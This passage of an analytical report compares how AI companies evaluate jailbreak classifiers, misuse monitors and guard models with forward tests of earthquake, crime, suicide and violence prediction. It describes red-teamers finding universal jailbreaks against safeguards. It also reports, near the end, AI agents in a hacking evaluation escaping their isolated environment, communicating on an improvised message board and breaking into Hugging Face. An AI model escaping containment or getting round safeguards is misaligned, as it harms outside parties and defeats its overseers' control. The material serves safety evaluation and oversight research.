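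Those calculations probably understate the uncertainty, because attempts cluster when one attacker sends many variations on a single idea, which may number in the thousands. The rules also changed between campaigns. For the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. The higher reward and the samples probably helped the attackers, which would make the newer systems look worse than they are.

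The number of attempts depends on the classifier under test. To exclude people using the free access for other purposes, the researchers counted only requests from participants whom the classifier refused more than 5% of the time. A stricter classifier would put more participants above 5%, which would add attempts and lower the reported rate. The effect may be small, but a count based on who had signed up to attack would avoid it.

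Paid attackers can also miss weaknesses that others find. No participant in the reward program found a jailbreak that made the two-classifier system answer all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it with a lot of effort and automated tools. No participant has found a universal jailbreak for the final system either.

The researchers also tested the classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, all from attackers whose work had never gone into training them. This handles clustering sensibly, because a classifier can't score well simply by recognizing the style of an attacker it was trained on. However, the test was retrospective. When the researchers combined two classifiers, they chose the weights that did best on the exchanges used for the test. For the combination that includes the probe, equal weights did almost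 as well, so this choice probably didn't inflate the result much.

The recorded exchanges also made it possible to compare the small Claude classifier with a simpler method, the probe, as Mignan and Broccardo had done for the aftershock network. The probe performed almost as well as the classifier with a tiny fraction of the computation. The two tended to make different mistakes, and together they stopped more attacks than either did alone. The probe is simple only in a limited sense, since it relies on everything Claude has already computed about the conversation.

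### OpenAI's two-stage monitors

OpenAI uses a similar design, described in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a family of models in July. A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For the two larger models, Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal numbers, much like Anthropic's probe.

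The card gives a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, with no precision or false positive rate alongside. OpenAI measured recall on deliberately difficult examples, which experts checked. They included borderline or seemingly high-risk conversations from real traffic, examples from the company's investigators, and synthetic ones. The recall figures therefore depend on the mix, and adding easier examples would raise them.

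It makes sense to include the conversations from investigators, because OpenAI wants to be sure of catching those cases. But somebody has already found them, so they can't include forms of misuse that escape both the monitor and the investigators. This is another case of verification bias. The synthetic examples cover some behavior that OpenAI hasn't seen in real traffic, but only if someone thought of it.

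OpenAI also says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier models' safeguards did. The increase could come from better detection or just from a lower threshold, as with the new rule for police referrals after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A lower threshold would also block many more harmless requests. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards will probably affect harmless users, and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

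OpenAI does report both kinds of error for the refusals it trains into the models themselves. On its biology test, Sol handled 94.3% of severe requests safely, down from 95.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. But it avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of harmless requests, up from 91.7%. Reporting both figures lets readers see that Sol is slightly less strict and much more useful to biologists.

The nonprofit SecureBio also reports both kinds of error. It tests whether a model and its safeguards refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes SecureBio's results.

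| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused, of requests that SecureBio marked for refusal | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Allowed, of harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |
| Precision if one biology question in 1,000 should be refused | 6% | 2% |

The last row is calculated from an assumed base rate. Astra's recall is 17 points higher, but its false positive rate rose from 1% to 4.7%, so a smaller share of its refusals would be correct. That is an improvement only if a dangerous answer is sufficiently worse than a needless refusal. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* notes that the best models refuse over 90% of its high-risk prompts.

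### Attacks chosen because they worked before

OpenAI's September card also compares how well its models resist jailbreaks without their monitors. On a set of attacks about high-risk biology, Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. The attacks came from models that OpenAI had told to break its earlier models. A model will do badly on attacks selected because they defeat it, and almost any other model will look better. OpenAI explains that it expected the older models' scores and that they don't represent real traffic. Half of the attacks came from a program that played no part in Astra's training, so Astra is probably much more robust, but the gap between the scores is a poor measure of how much more.

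A similar problem arises when a company fixes a weakness and then tests the fix with the same attack. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to search for universal jailbreaks. With the best one it found, the model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks while the safeguards were running. After OpenAI added protections, the success rate with that jailbreak fell to zero.

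The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the same safeguards with new attacks. According to OpenAI, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one, but the institute expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy. Real attackers can't, so they would probably need longer. Still, these results are better evidence of how the safeguards would handle new attacks than a retest with a known attack.

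### A forecast that OpenAI could not check

One part of the July card comes close to a forward test. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had Sol write a new final answer to each, and used an automatic grader to count the answers that broke OpenAI's rules. It used that count to forecast how often Sol would break the rules in real use. For example, it expected 8.6 violations of the harassment policy in every 100,000 answers.

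This forecast concerns what the model will write rather than what users will do, but it has several of the features seismologists look for. The target is defined, the conversations are roughly representative, and OpenAI made the forecast before the release. The natural reference rule is to predict no change from the previous model, and for most categories the forecast hardly differed from it. OpenAI found significant changes in only two categories. It expected forbidden sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and unsafe answers about mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to change by chance.

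OpenAI had published similar estimates earlier for GPT-5.5, but it couldn't fairly compare them with what happened because it had since changed its simulation so much. It promised to make such checks a priority. CSEP avoided this problem by running each earthquake model's original code for years.

As a substitute, OpenAI used its new method to simulate GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic. The simulated rates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones, which is encouraging, but OpenAI already had the real rates when it made the comparison. It also reports that in its separate research, such forecasts correlated highly with later results.

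OpenAI could use the same representative conversations to test its misuse monitors. If reviewers labeled samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations, the company could directly estimate the monitors' precision and get a rough base rate of misuse.

### Benchmarks with too many harmful examples

Developers also sell or give away *guard models*, which are language models that check the requests sent to other models and the answers they give. Buyers often compare guard models on public benchmarks, where harmful examples commonly make up a third or half of the total. This keeps the benchmarks small and cheap to build, since a realistic set of 10,000 conversations might contain only one harmful example. But the high share of harmful examples can also cause a benchmark to rank guard models in the wrong order.

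A common summary score is *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. For example, one hypothetical guard model catches more misuse, while another raises far fewer false alarms.

| | Guard A | Guard B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| F1 if half the examples are harmful | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| F1 if one in 10,000 is harmful | 0.004 | 0.12 |
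| Precision if one in 10,000 is harmful | 0.2% | 6.5% |

Guard A scores higher on the benchmark, but on real traffic it would produce over 500 false alarms for every case of misuse it caught, compared with about 14 for Guard B. A company should know this before choosing, though it might still prefer A if misses are disastrous and a second stage can clear the false alarms with little effort.

Small benchmarks also can't measure the low false positive rates that large platforms need. A guard model with a false positive rate of 0.05% would make no mistakes on 1,000 harmless examples about 61% of the time. But worse models could also get a perfect result, which is compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%. Measuring a rate of 0.05% to within about a fifth takes about 200,000 harmless examples. Artificial examples may not help much, since real users write harmless things that no tester would think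 of.

Relative improvements are also hard to interpret without the starting rate. In a post about sensitive conversations, OpenAI reported that a new feature had improved safe responses by 52% in cases involving harm to others. That could mean a rise from 50% to 76% or from 10% to about 15%.

### Counting reports, bans and referrals

Companies' published counts of their actions against misuse are easy to misread. For example, OpenAI's total of 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026 is a count of reports, not offenders. In its report for the first half of 2025, OpenAI explains that it may send several reports about the same user or image, and that the total includes follow-up reports.

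The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong, in addition to counts of moderation actions. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* accompanies spreadsheets with the company's data for that year. According to the letter, one piece of content can lead to several counted actions, for example if OpenAI removes it and also closes the account. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service, so the number of suspensions is not the number of people who lost access. OpenAI also cautions that figures may not be comparable between services or years.

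Appeals can reveal some mistaken bans, but they don't give a reliable error rate. Suppose a company bans 100,000 accounts, 4,000 users appeal, and the company restores 400 accounts. It could report an error rate of 0.4% of bans or 10% of appeals. Neither figure measures the share of bans that were wrong, because spammers tend to open a new account rather than appeal, and some innocent users give up. If reviewers re-examined 1,000 random bans without seeing the original decision and found 60 mistakes, the company could estimate that about 6,000 of the 100,000 bans were wrong. Appeals also can't reveal accounts that the company should have banned but missed, because their owners have no ban to appeal.

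People whom a company reports to the police may not know there is a decision to appeal, which makes OpenAI's figure of over 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026 especially hard to check. Rijo notes that OpenAI also didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, or how many concerned threats to specific people. OpenAI's only supporting examples were the Brazilian arrest and a cyberstalking case in Florida.

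Even the total number of referrals alone sets an upper limit on recall, just as the flag rate set one on precision. Suppose 500 million people use the service and one in 100,000 of them commits serious violence each quarter. Then 200 referrals could cover at most 4% of those 5,000 people. Most violent people probably never mention their plans to a chatbot, so a low figure wouldn't necessarily be OpenAI's fault. But it would mean that referrals can prevent only a small part of the violence that users commit.

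OpenAI could learn more about the cases it misses from the requests it receives from government agencies. In the first half of 2026, it received 28 emergency requests for user data and 146 requests for the content of conversations, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Some of these must concern serious crimes that the police discovered on their own. OpenAI could check how many of those users it had already flagged, leaving out any case that began with its own referral. The sample would be small and unrepresentative, but it wouldn't depend on what OpenAI's detectors had flagged.

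A flag also doesn't help if nobody reads it in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with reading disturbing messages. An evaluator should therefore measure the share of real cases that someone acts on in time, as well as the share the classifier flags.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with further reports every six months. ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. Either step could be triggered in error. Rijo notes that OpenAI has promised "relevant data" and anonymized examples but hasn't listed the metrics it will publish. It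 has not committed to giving the number of bans, conversations ended, or referrals by country.

### Comparison with earthquake forecasts

The table compares three of these evaluations with CSEP's test of next-day earthquake forecasts in California.

| | Earthquake forecasts | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's biology monitor | OpenAI's police referrals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Magnitude 3.95 or more, in a given cell on a given day | Staged attacks that answer more than five of eight questions; none stated for live traffic | Test examples that experts checked | "Imminent and credible" harm, with no time limit or probability |
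| Reference | A fixed map based on past earthquakes | Anthropic's earlier classifiers | GPT-5.5's monitor | None published |
| Coverage | Part of the score, through the expected totals | 0.05% of requests | Not reported beside recall | Over 200 referrals from an unstated number of users |
| Timing | Forecasts fixed before each day began | Attacks staged for the test; flags counted for one month | Past and synthetic conversations | Outcomes not published |
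| Independent scorer | A testing center that ran the code | None; Anthropic scored attacks by paid outsiders | None for recall; outsiders searched for jailbreaks | None |

Anthropic's shadow deployment is the closest to a forward test, because it ran a finished system on live traffic and recorded every flag. It mainly lacks labels. A company could compare such a system with a reference rule by freezing both, setting them to flag the same number of requests, and running them for a month. Reviewers would then need to read and label only the requests on which the two disagree.

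Suppose the new classifier and an old keyword list each flag 5,000 requests, and 3,000 of these are the same. Reviewers judge that 20% of the 2,000 requests that only the classifier flagged are harmful, compared with 5% of the 2,000 that only the list flagged. The classifier has caught 400 harmful requests that the list missed, and the list has caught 100 that the classifier missed. The classifier has thus caught 300 more harmful requests with the same number of flags. This holds even if nobody knows how many harmful requests both missed.

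### The companies' side

The companies have good reasons not to evaluate their classifiers exactly as seismologists evaluate forecasts. A filter is meant to block answers that break a rule, not to predict whether the user will do harm. A mistaken refusal also harms the user far less than a police visit, so a company could reasonably accept 499 needless refusals for each dangerous answer it stops.

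That defense covers only individual answers. OpenAI may also use flags to restrict or ban an account when it sees signs of malicious intent or "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes". The defense doesn't apply to those decisions, because OpenAI is then predicting what a person will do.

Red-teaming also accounts better than a test on ordinary traffic for attackers who, unlike earthquakes, adapt by trying one approach after another and using whichever works. A classifier that catches 99% of past misuse may offer little protection if someone can find the remaining 1% in an afternoon. The time needed to find an attack is therefore useful to measure, and the one serious attack on Anthropic's final system took 30 hours to find. Red-teaming can't measure how many real users are trying to get past the system, or how many of its daily flags are right.

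OpenAI argues that publishing some details would help attackers. It keeps a fuller account of its safeguards in an internal report and doesn't publish the thresholds at which it acts against accounts. Secrecy about thresholds is reasonable, since someone who knew the limit could stay just below it. But an attacker would probably gain little from learning that, say, 10% of flags are right. The companies have already published details that seem more useful to an attacker, such as the weights Anthropic gives its two scores and the fact that OpenAI's recall is lower for cybersecurity than for biology.

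An outside evaluator could see the confidential details and publish only the results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four research organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. They will work on site, under rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. A group like this could freeze a classifier, draw its own sample of flags and report the classifier's precision without revealing the threshold.

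## What forward tests of crime, suicide and violence prediction found

There is almost no published evidence on how well AI misuse detectors predict what users go on to do. Police forces, hospitals and courts have been predicting crime, suicide and violence for decades, and researchers have checked many of those predictions against later events.

### Burglaries as aftershocks

Burglars often return to a house they have already burgled, or break into one nearby, because they know the weak points. A burglary therefore raises the risk of more burglaries nearby for a while, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2011) fitted a version of ETAS, an aftershock model, to 5,376 burglaries in Los Angeles. The model attributed about 13% of them to an earlier burglary, and about 63% of those were at the same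 house.

Mohler and colleagues then had the model flag the riskiest tenth of the area for each day of 2005. The flagged places contained 660 of 2,627 burglaries, or 25%. Those flagged by a hotspot map, which marks the places near recent crimes, contained 547, or 21%. Mohler and colleagues attribute the difference to the background rate, which the map left out because it used only the previous eight weeks of crimes. When they tuned the map to capture as many burglaries as possible, it did best using the previous 39 weeks. The model's advantage seems to have come more from accounting for which streets are always risky than from the aftershocks.

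The seismologist David Marsan, whose method they had adapted, later tried it on Chicago crime data at the request of a sociologist, Bilel Benbouzid. Benbouzid reports in *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation* that contagion contributed only 1.7% in Marsan's best model, and that Marsan doubted such models could beat simple hotspot maps. Mohler replied that the contribution varies from nothing to about half, depending on the city and type of crime, and that Marsan's version might have too many parameters.

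### The trials in Los Angeles and Kent

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested the model against professional crime analysts. For each 12-hour shift, the model and an analyst each predicted crime in 20 boxes measuring 150 by 150 meters. Patrols might prevent the crimes that a forecast predicted, so the researchers also scored forecasts that officers never saw. In two districts of Kent, England, patrols received neither set of boxes. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, officers received either the model's boxes or the analyst's, chosen at random each day, and the accuracy test used the other set.

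The table shows the share of crimes that occurred inside the boxes. Mohler and colleagues calculated the scores for the hotspot maps after the trial.

| Forecast | Maidstone, Kent | Sevenoaks, Kent | Southwest, Los Angeles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random boxes | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Map of the past 3 days | 2.9% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| Map of the past 7 days | 6.2% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Crime analyst | 6.8% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
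| Model | 9.8% | 6.8% | 4.7% |

The model predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as large a share of crimes as the analysts did. The analysts spent hours a day on the task but did not beat a map of the past week's crimes by a statistically significant margin. The model outperformed that map by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9.

A map of the past year's crime would have been harder to beat than the analyst. The model used 365 days of data, and its boxes hardly moved. In Southwest, 97% of them were in the same place the next day and 62% were still there a month later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. The model may have won mainly because it kept marking the worst streets while the analyst followed the latest crimes. Mohler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a similar model beat long-term maps of homicide, but that test was retrospective. Their own trial doesn't show whether the model won for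 this reason or because it could predict crime better than a long-term map.

Even the most accurate forecast was wrong about most boxes. In Southwest, the model's approximately 4,680 boxes over 117 days contained 46 crimes, about one per 100 boxes.

Mohler and colleagues also estimate that patrolling the model's boxes cut crime by 7.4%, while patrolling the analysts' boxes had no significant effect. But they obtained this figure by comparing days with more and less patrol time, and officers patrolled the boxes when they had time to spare. Officers have less spare time on days with many crimes, so days with more patrol time would have less crime even if patrols did nothing. Total crime was almost the same whichever boxes officers received. The Foothill division averaged 5.6 crimes a day either way, and North Hollywood averaged 8.7 with the model's boxes and 8.9 with the analyst's.

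Mohler and another researcher on the trial had co-founded PredPol, which sells crime forecasts to police, and three more sat on its advisory board. The trial was still a better test than most commercial detectors get, because it had a fixed target, a comparison with human forecasters, and forecasts made before the crimes.

### Plainfield's 23,631 predictions

The Markup, a news organization, found old predictions by PredPol (later renamed Geolitica) on an unsecured server. It compared the predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the city's crime reports from February to December 2018. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions matched a reported crime, a success rate below half a percent.

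Plainfield had bought the software but rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols, so the city was accidentally running a shadow deployment. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) excluded the 129 predictions where an officer had happened to visit the box. It counted a match only if the place, shift and type of crime were all correct, but enlarged the boxes slightly to give the software some leeway.

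| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Share of predictions that matched a crime | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes caught | 20 (14%) | 8 (7%) |

The two studies measured different things, so these results don't refute the Los Angeles trial. Mohler and colleagues compared the share of crimes their model caught with the share a rival forecast caught, while The Markup's headline figure is the precision of the boxes, with no rival forecast for comparison. The two studies found similar precision, about 1% in Southwest and 0.6% for robbery and assault in Plainfield. Precision is this low because a box the size of a city block will nearly always have no robberies in half a day, however well someone chooses it. Across all predicted crime types, the software caught 34 of Plainfield's 336 crimes, or 10%, which is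 at least as high as the share Mohler's model caught in either country.

The Markup judged the software slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map". By a rough calculation, that seems fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so the robbery and assault boxes covered at most about 2% of the city at any moment, yet 14% of those crimes fell inside them, about seven times the share expected from random placement. The burglary boxes covered up to 3.7% of the city, and 7% of burglaries fell inside them. Randomly placed boxes would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

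Random boxes are easy to beat, though. The Markup cites a Seattle study that found half of all reported crime on 4.5% of the city's blocks, and any officer who knew those blocks could do better than random boxes. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which had dropped the software, wrote that many officers thought their own predictions were similar to the software's. Nobody has published a comparison of the software with a map of Plainfield's past crimes, which would settle the matter there. Like every study of this kind, that comparison would include only reported crimes, and in 2019 only 41% of victims of violence in the United States said they had told the police.

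### A forecasting contest in Portland

In 2017 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, ran a forecasting contest that came close to seismology's standards. Entrants had data on five years of calls to the police in Portland, Oregon, and had to submit their forecasts by February 28. The institute then compared the forecasts with the calls that came in from March to May. The contest covered four categories of call, from burglary to all calls combined, and five periods, from one week to three months. Entrants could flag between 0.25 and 0.75 of the city's roughly 148 square miles.

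The organizers fixed nearly everything in advance, but they used two scores that rewarded different strategies. The *prediction accuracy index* (PAI) is the share of crimes caught divided by the share of the area flagged. Seismologists would call this the probability gain with plain coverage. The *prediction efficiency index* (PEI) is the number of crimes caught divided by the maximum possible when flagging the same total area.

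For a rare crime such as burglary, a perfect forecaster could catch every case within even the smallest permitted area. Flagging more area can then only raise the PEI, but it will usually lower the PAI, because forecasters flag the places where they expect the most crime first. Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues (2018) say in *Scalable High-Resolution Forecasting of Sparse Spatiotemporal Events with Kernel Methods* that they chose to maximize the PEI "somewhat arbitrarily". The other leading team, Mohler and Porter (2017), chose the PAI in *Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts* and used the smallest cells allowed. Both teams won many categories. Mohler and Porter point out that the conflict between the two measures disappears if everyone has to flag the same amount of area, as a police force with a fixed number of patrols would.

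The PAI was also very unstable for rare crimes. Portland had 20 burglaries in the first week, and one of them fell inside the area flagged by one of Mohler and Porter's models, which gave the model an apparently impressive PAI of 29.5. With no burglaries in that area it would have scored zero, and with two it would have scored 59. Over two weeks, their two models differed by 14.3 points, the value of a single burglary. The shape of the grid also affected the scores, and letting it rotate raised one model's burglary score from 13.6 to 18.1.

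Flaxman and colleagues compared their entry with an ordinary heatmap of past crimes. Their model had the better PEI in 90% of cases, by an average of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its advantage was largest for rare crimes over short periods, where the heatmap sometimes missed every burglary. The heatmap did better for burglaries over two and three months. For all calls combined, the best entrants reached nearly 90% of the possible maximum within a week, but the winning forecasts caught only a low double-digit percentage of the rare crimes. Adding more weeks hardly helped with burglary, which may mean that its timing and place are partly unpredictable.

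A later method casts doubt on how much complexity hotspot forecasting needs. Lee, SooHyun and Eck, in *A Theory-Driven Algorithm for Real-Time Crime Hot Spot Forecasting*, combined long-term hotspots with recent crime counts in an Excel spreadsheet and report high accuracy in Portland and Cincinnati, though they had the advantage of designing the method after the contest. Criminologists still haven't agreed on what makes a forecast good. White and Hunt (2022), in *Measuring How Relatively “Good” a Hot-spot Map Is*, found that the PAI remained the dominant score in practice, despite concerns about its method.

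### Suicide prediction

Predicting what a particular person will do is closer to a misuse detector's task. Hospitals have the records to attempt this for suicide, and the results clearly show the base-rate problem.

*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies with over 14 million participants. Most models had an overall accuracy of 0.80 or more, but for deaths by suicide, most had a precision of 1% or less.

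Newer methods still have this problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering more than 35 million medical records. The algorithms rated as low-risk more than half of the people who later died by suicide or came to hospital after harming themselves. Of those rated high-risk, about 6% died by suicide and fewer than 20% returned to hospital after self-harm. The 6% is higher than the figure in the earlier review, but the two reviews covered different populations with different base rates.

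*Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* (Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell, 2014) found that about 16% of people treated in hospital for self-harm returned for the same reason within a year. Simply flagging every such patient, without an algorithm, therefore has a precision of about 16% for repeated self-harm. The algorithms don't look very impressive against this baseline, though the comparison is loose because the studies followed different patients for different periods. The simple rule also can't catch a first attempt, where a model could add the most.

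Most of these studies scored models on old records. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, instead ran a model silently on nearly 78,000 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for 296 days. The model still ranked patients well by risk in live use, but its precision remained low. In the highest-scoring group, staff would have had to screen 271 people to find one who attempted suicide within 30 days, a precision of about 0.4%, and 23 to find one with recorded suicidal thoughts.

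### Violence risk and threats of attack

Courts and psychiatric hospitals use structured tools to judge who will be violent. Some add up points for facts like age and criminal history, while others give a clinician a fixed list of factors to weigh. They cover long periods. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, one of the best known, estimates the chance of violent reoffending over seven or ten years, so it is little help to someone deciding whether a threat is imminent.

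*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour in 73 samples involving 24 827 people* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) found that 41% of those whom violence tools judged to be at risk went on to offend violently, compared with 9% of those judged low-risk. That precision is far higher than in suicide prediction, largely because violence is common in the groups studied, mostly offenders and psychiatric patients. It would not carry over to ordinary chatbot users.

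Tools that predict reoffending seem to add little to a count of past offenses. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, studied COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, on defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time on whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years. A formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time. Both did better than always predicting no new arrest, which would have been right about 55% of the time, but COMPAS was no more accurate than the simple formula.

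In *A Coffee Can, Factor Analysis, and Prediction of Antisocial Behavior*, Kroner, Mills and Reddon (2005) mixed the items from four established tools and drew some at random from a coffee can to make new tools. The new tools predicted reoffending about as well as the originals. The choice of items evidently mattered little, probably because most of them reflect the same history of antisocial behavior.

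Tools for threats of targeted attack have a much weaker record. The TRAP-18, which investigators use for possible lone terrorists, lists eight warning behaviors, such as planning an attack or telling a third party about it, and ten longer-term characteristics. It gives neither a probability nor a time limit. Researchers have mostly tested it by comparing known attackers with people who worried the authorities but never attacked. This comparison can show which signs are more common among attackers, but not how many people with those signs never attack anyone. Investigators can't rely on a count of past attacks either, because most attackers have no earlier ones.

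### When a weak warning is still worth acting on

In all three fields, most of the predictive power comes from past behavior. More elaborate methods sometimes improve on predictions from past behavior alone, as in Portland, but they often add little or have never been compared with them. Unlike most of these tools, a misuse detector can use what a person is writing now. It is not yet known whether those words predict violence better than a record of earlier bans, but a company could test this.

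Low precision matters less when the response is quick and likely to help. If a suicide screening takes five minutes, staff spend about 23 hours screening 271 patients to reach one who would otherwise attempt suicide within a month. Many hospitals would accept that, provided the screening leads to useful care. Most of the other 270 patients lose only a few minutes, and some will be in distress and glad to be asked.

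*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to deliver such warnings in a randomized trial at three Vanderbilt neurology clinics. The model raised alerts at about 8% of 7,732 visits. Doctors assessed the patient's risk after 42% of alerts that interrupted their work and 4% of those that only appeared in the chart. The trial was too small to show whether the alerts prevented any suicide attempts.

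The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs a program, REACH VET, that flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted suicide risk. Clinicians then review their care and contact them. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) found that the program was associated with more outpatient care, more safety plans and fewer recorded suicide attempts, but not with fewer deaths. The study was not a randomized trial, so some of the difference may have other causes.

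Police patrols can work in the same way. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) report that for a year Pittsburgh sent officers to predicted hotspots covering 0.5% of the city. Serious violent crime fell there compared with similar hotspots that got no extra patrols. Most patrols will find no crime, but they can still deter it, and they don't accuse anyone in particular. Residents may still feel accused if officers use the prediction as a reason to stop and search them.

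The equivalent for an AI company might be showing a crisis line, which is easy to justify even if only one in 271 users who see it is in danger.

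## Warnings about new kinds of AI risk

Police and hospitals can build a reference rule from past burglaries or cases of self-harm. Nobody can do that directly for a harm that has never happened, such as the first break-in by AI agents acting without a human attacker. People who warn of such harms may have real foresight, but an evaluator has no base rate to compare their warnings with, and many of the warnings are too vague to be proved wrong.

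### What the warnings predict

Most sources of warnings about new AI risks describe what is already happening or what could happen, rather than what will.

| Source | What it states | What would show it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company threat report | Certain banned accounts were running certain schemes | Evidence that the company misread the accounts |
| Conversation clustering | Many users are having a certain kind of conversation now | Reviewers find that the conversations are harmless or unrelated |
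| Incident database | Someone reported a certain harm | Evidence that the report was false |
| Expert risk list | A certain kind of harm could happen | Almost nothing, unless the list gives dates |

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is a typical threat report. It covers romance scammers who targeted Indonesian men, fake law firms that preyed on fraud victims, and a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who tried to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI had already banned all these accounts. It publishes the cases to help others recognize similar schemes, on the assumption that they will recur, but the case studies include no forecast of how often. OpenAI could have predicted in February what share of the scam networks it banned by August would use an automated chatbot, as one of the romance scams did. The baseline would be the share among networks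 it had banned before.

Anthropic's Clio groups similar conversations so that analysts can look for unfamiliar abuse, and it could support a stricter test. Each month, the analysts could mark the 20 groups they expect to grow most in the next quarter. The baseline would be the 20 groups that grew most in the previous quarter. If eight of the analysts' groups and seven of the baseline groups doubled in size, the analysts would have shown almost no foresight. They would have to define each group in advance and keep that definition, because a new run of Clio may divide the conversations differently.

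Incident databases are more useful for checking forecasts than for making them, though they have gaps even for that purpose. A rising count may reflect more harm, more AI use or more press coverage. Risk lists can be too broad. One that includes "cyberattacks", "fraud" and "loss of control" will cover nearly anything that goes wrong, so its creators can always point to an entry that came true.

### The signals before the Hugging Face breach

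In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report that lists several earlier signs of trouble.

| Date | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know how significant this was |
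| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| July 5 | An alert after an outage led responders to a serious compromise of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI investigated and connected its agents to the breach the next day |

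The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, so the last alert came too late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The company put it more mildly, writing that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Investigators who know how an incident ended can nearly always find early signs of it. To judge whether those signs were informative, they would also need to count the similar signs that no incident followed. Suppose OpenAI's responders had dismissed five alerts like the one on June 27 over the previous year. One serious breach in six alerts would be a strong reason to stop the next evaluation that triggered such an alert. If they had dismissed 500, the same alert would have been much weaker evidence of a breach.

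The number of similar alerts depends on what counts as similar. By the time staff decided not to stop the evaluation, responders had traced the unusual network traffic to agents using an improvised message board. The fair comparison is therefore with other alerts that an investigation had confirmed as unauthorized behavior by agents, rather than with all alerts about unusual traffic, which may be constant and mostly harmless. There were probably far fewer confirmed cases, which makes the decision look worse than a count of raw alerts would.

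Pausing an evaluation also does little harm compared with calling the police on a user. If a breach is 1,000 times as bad as a needless pause, even one breach in 500 alerts would have justified stopping. But stopping might not have been enough, since OpenAI acted on July 5 and agents were back on the internet by July 8.

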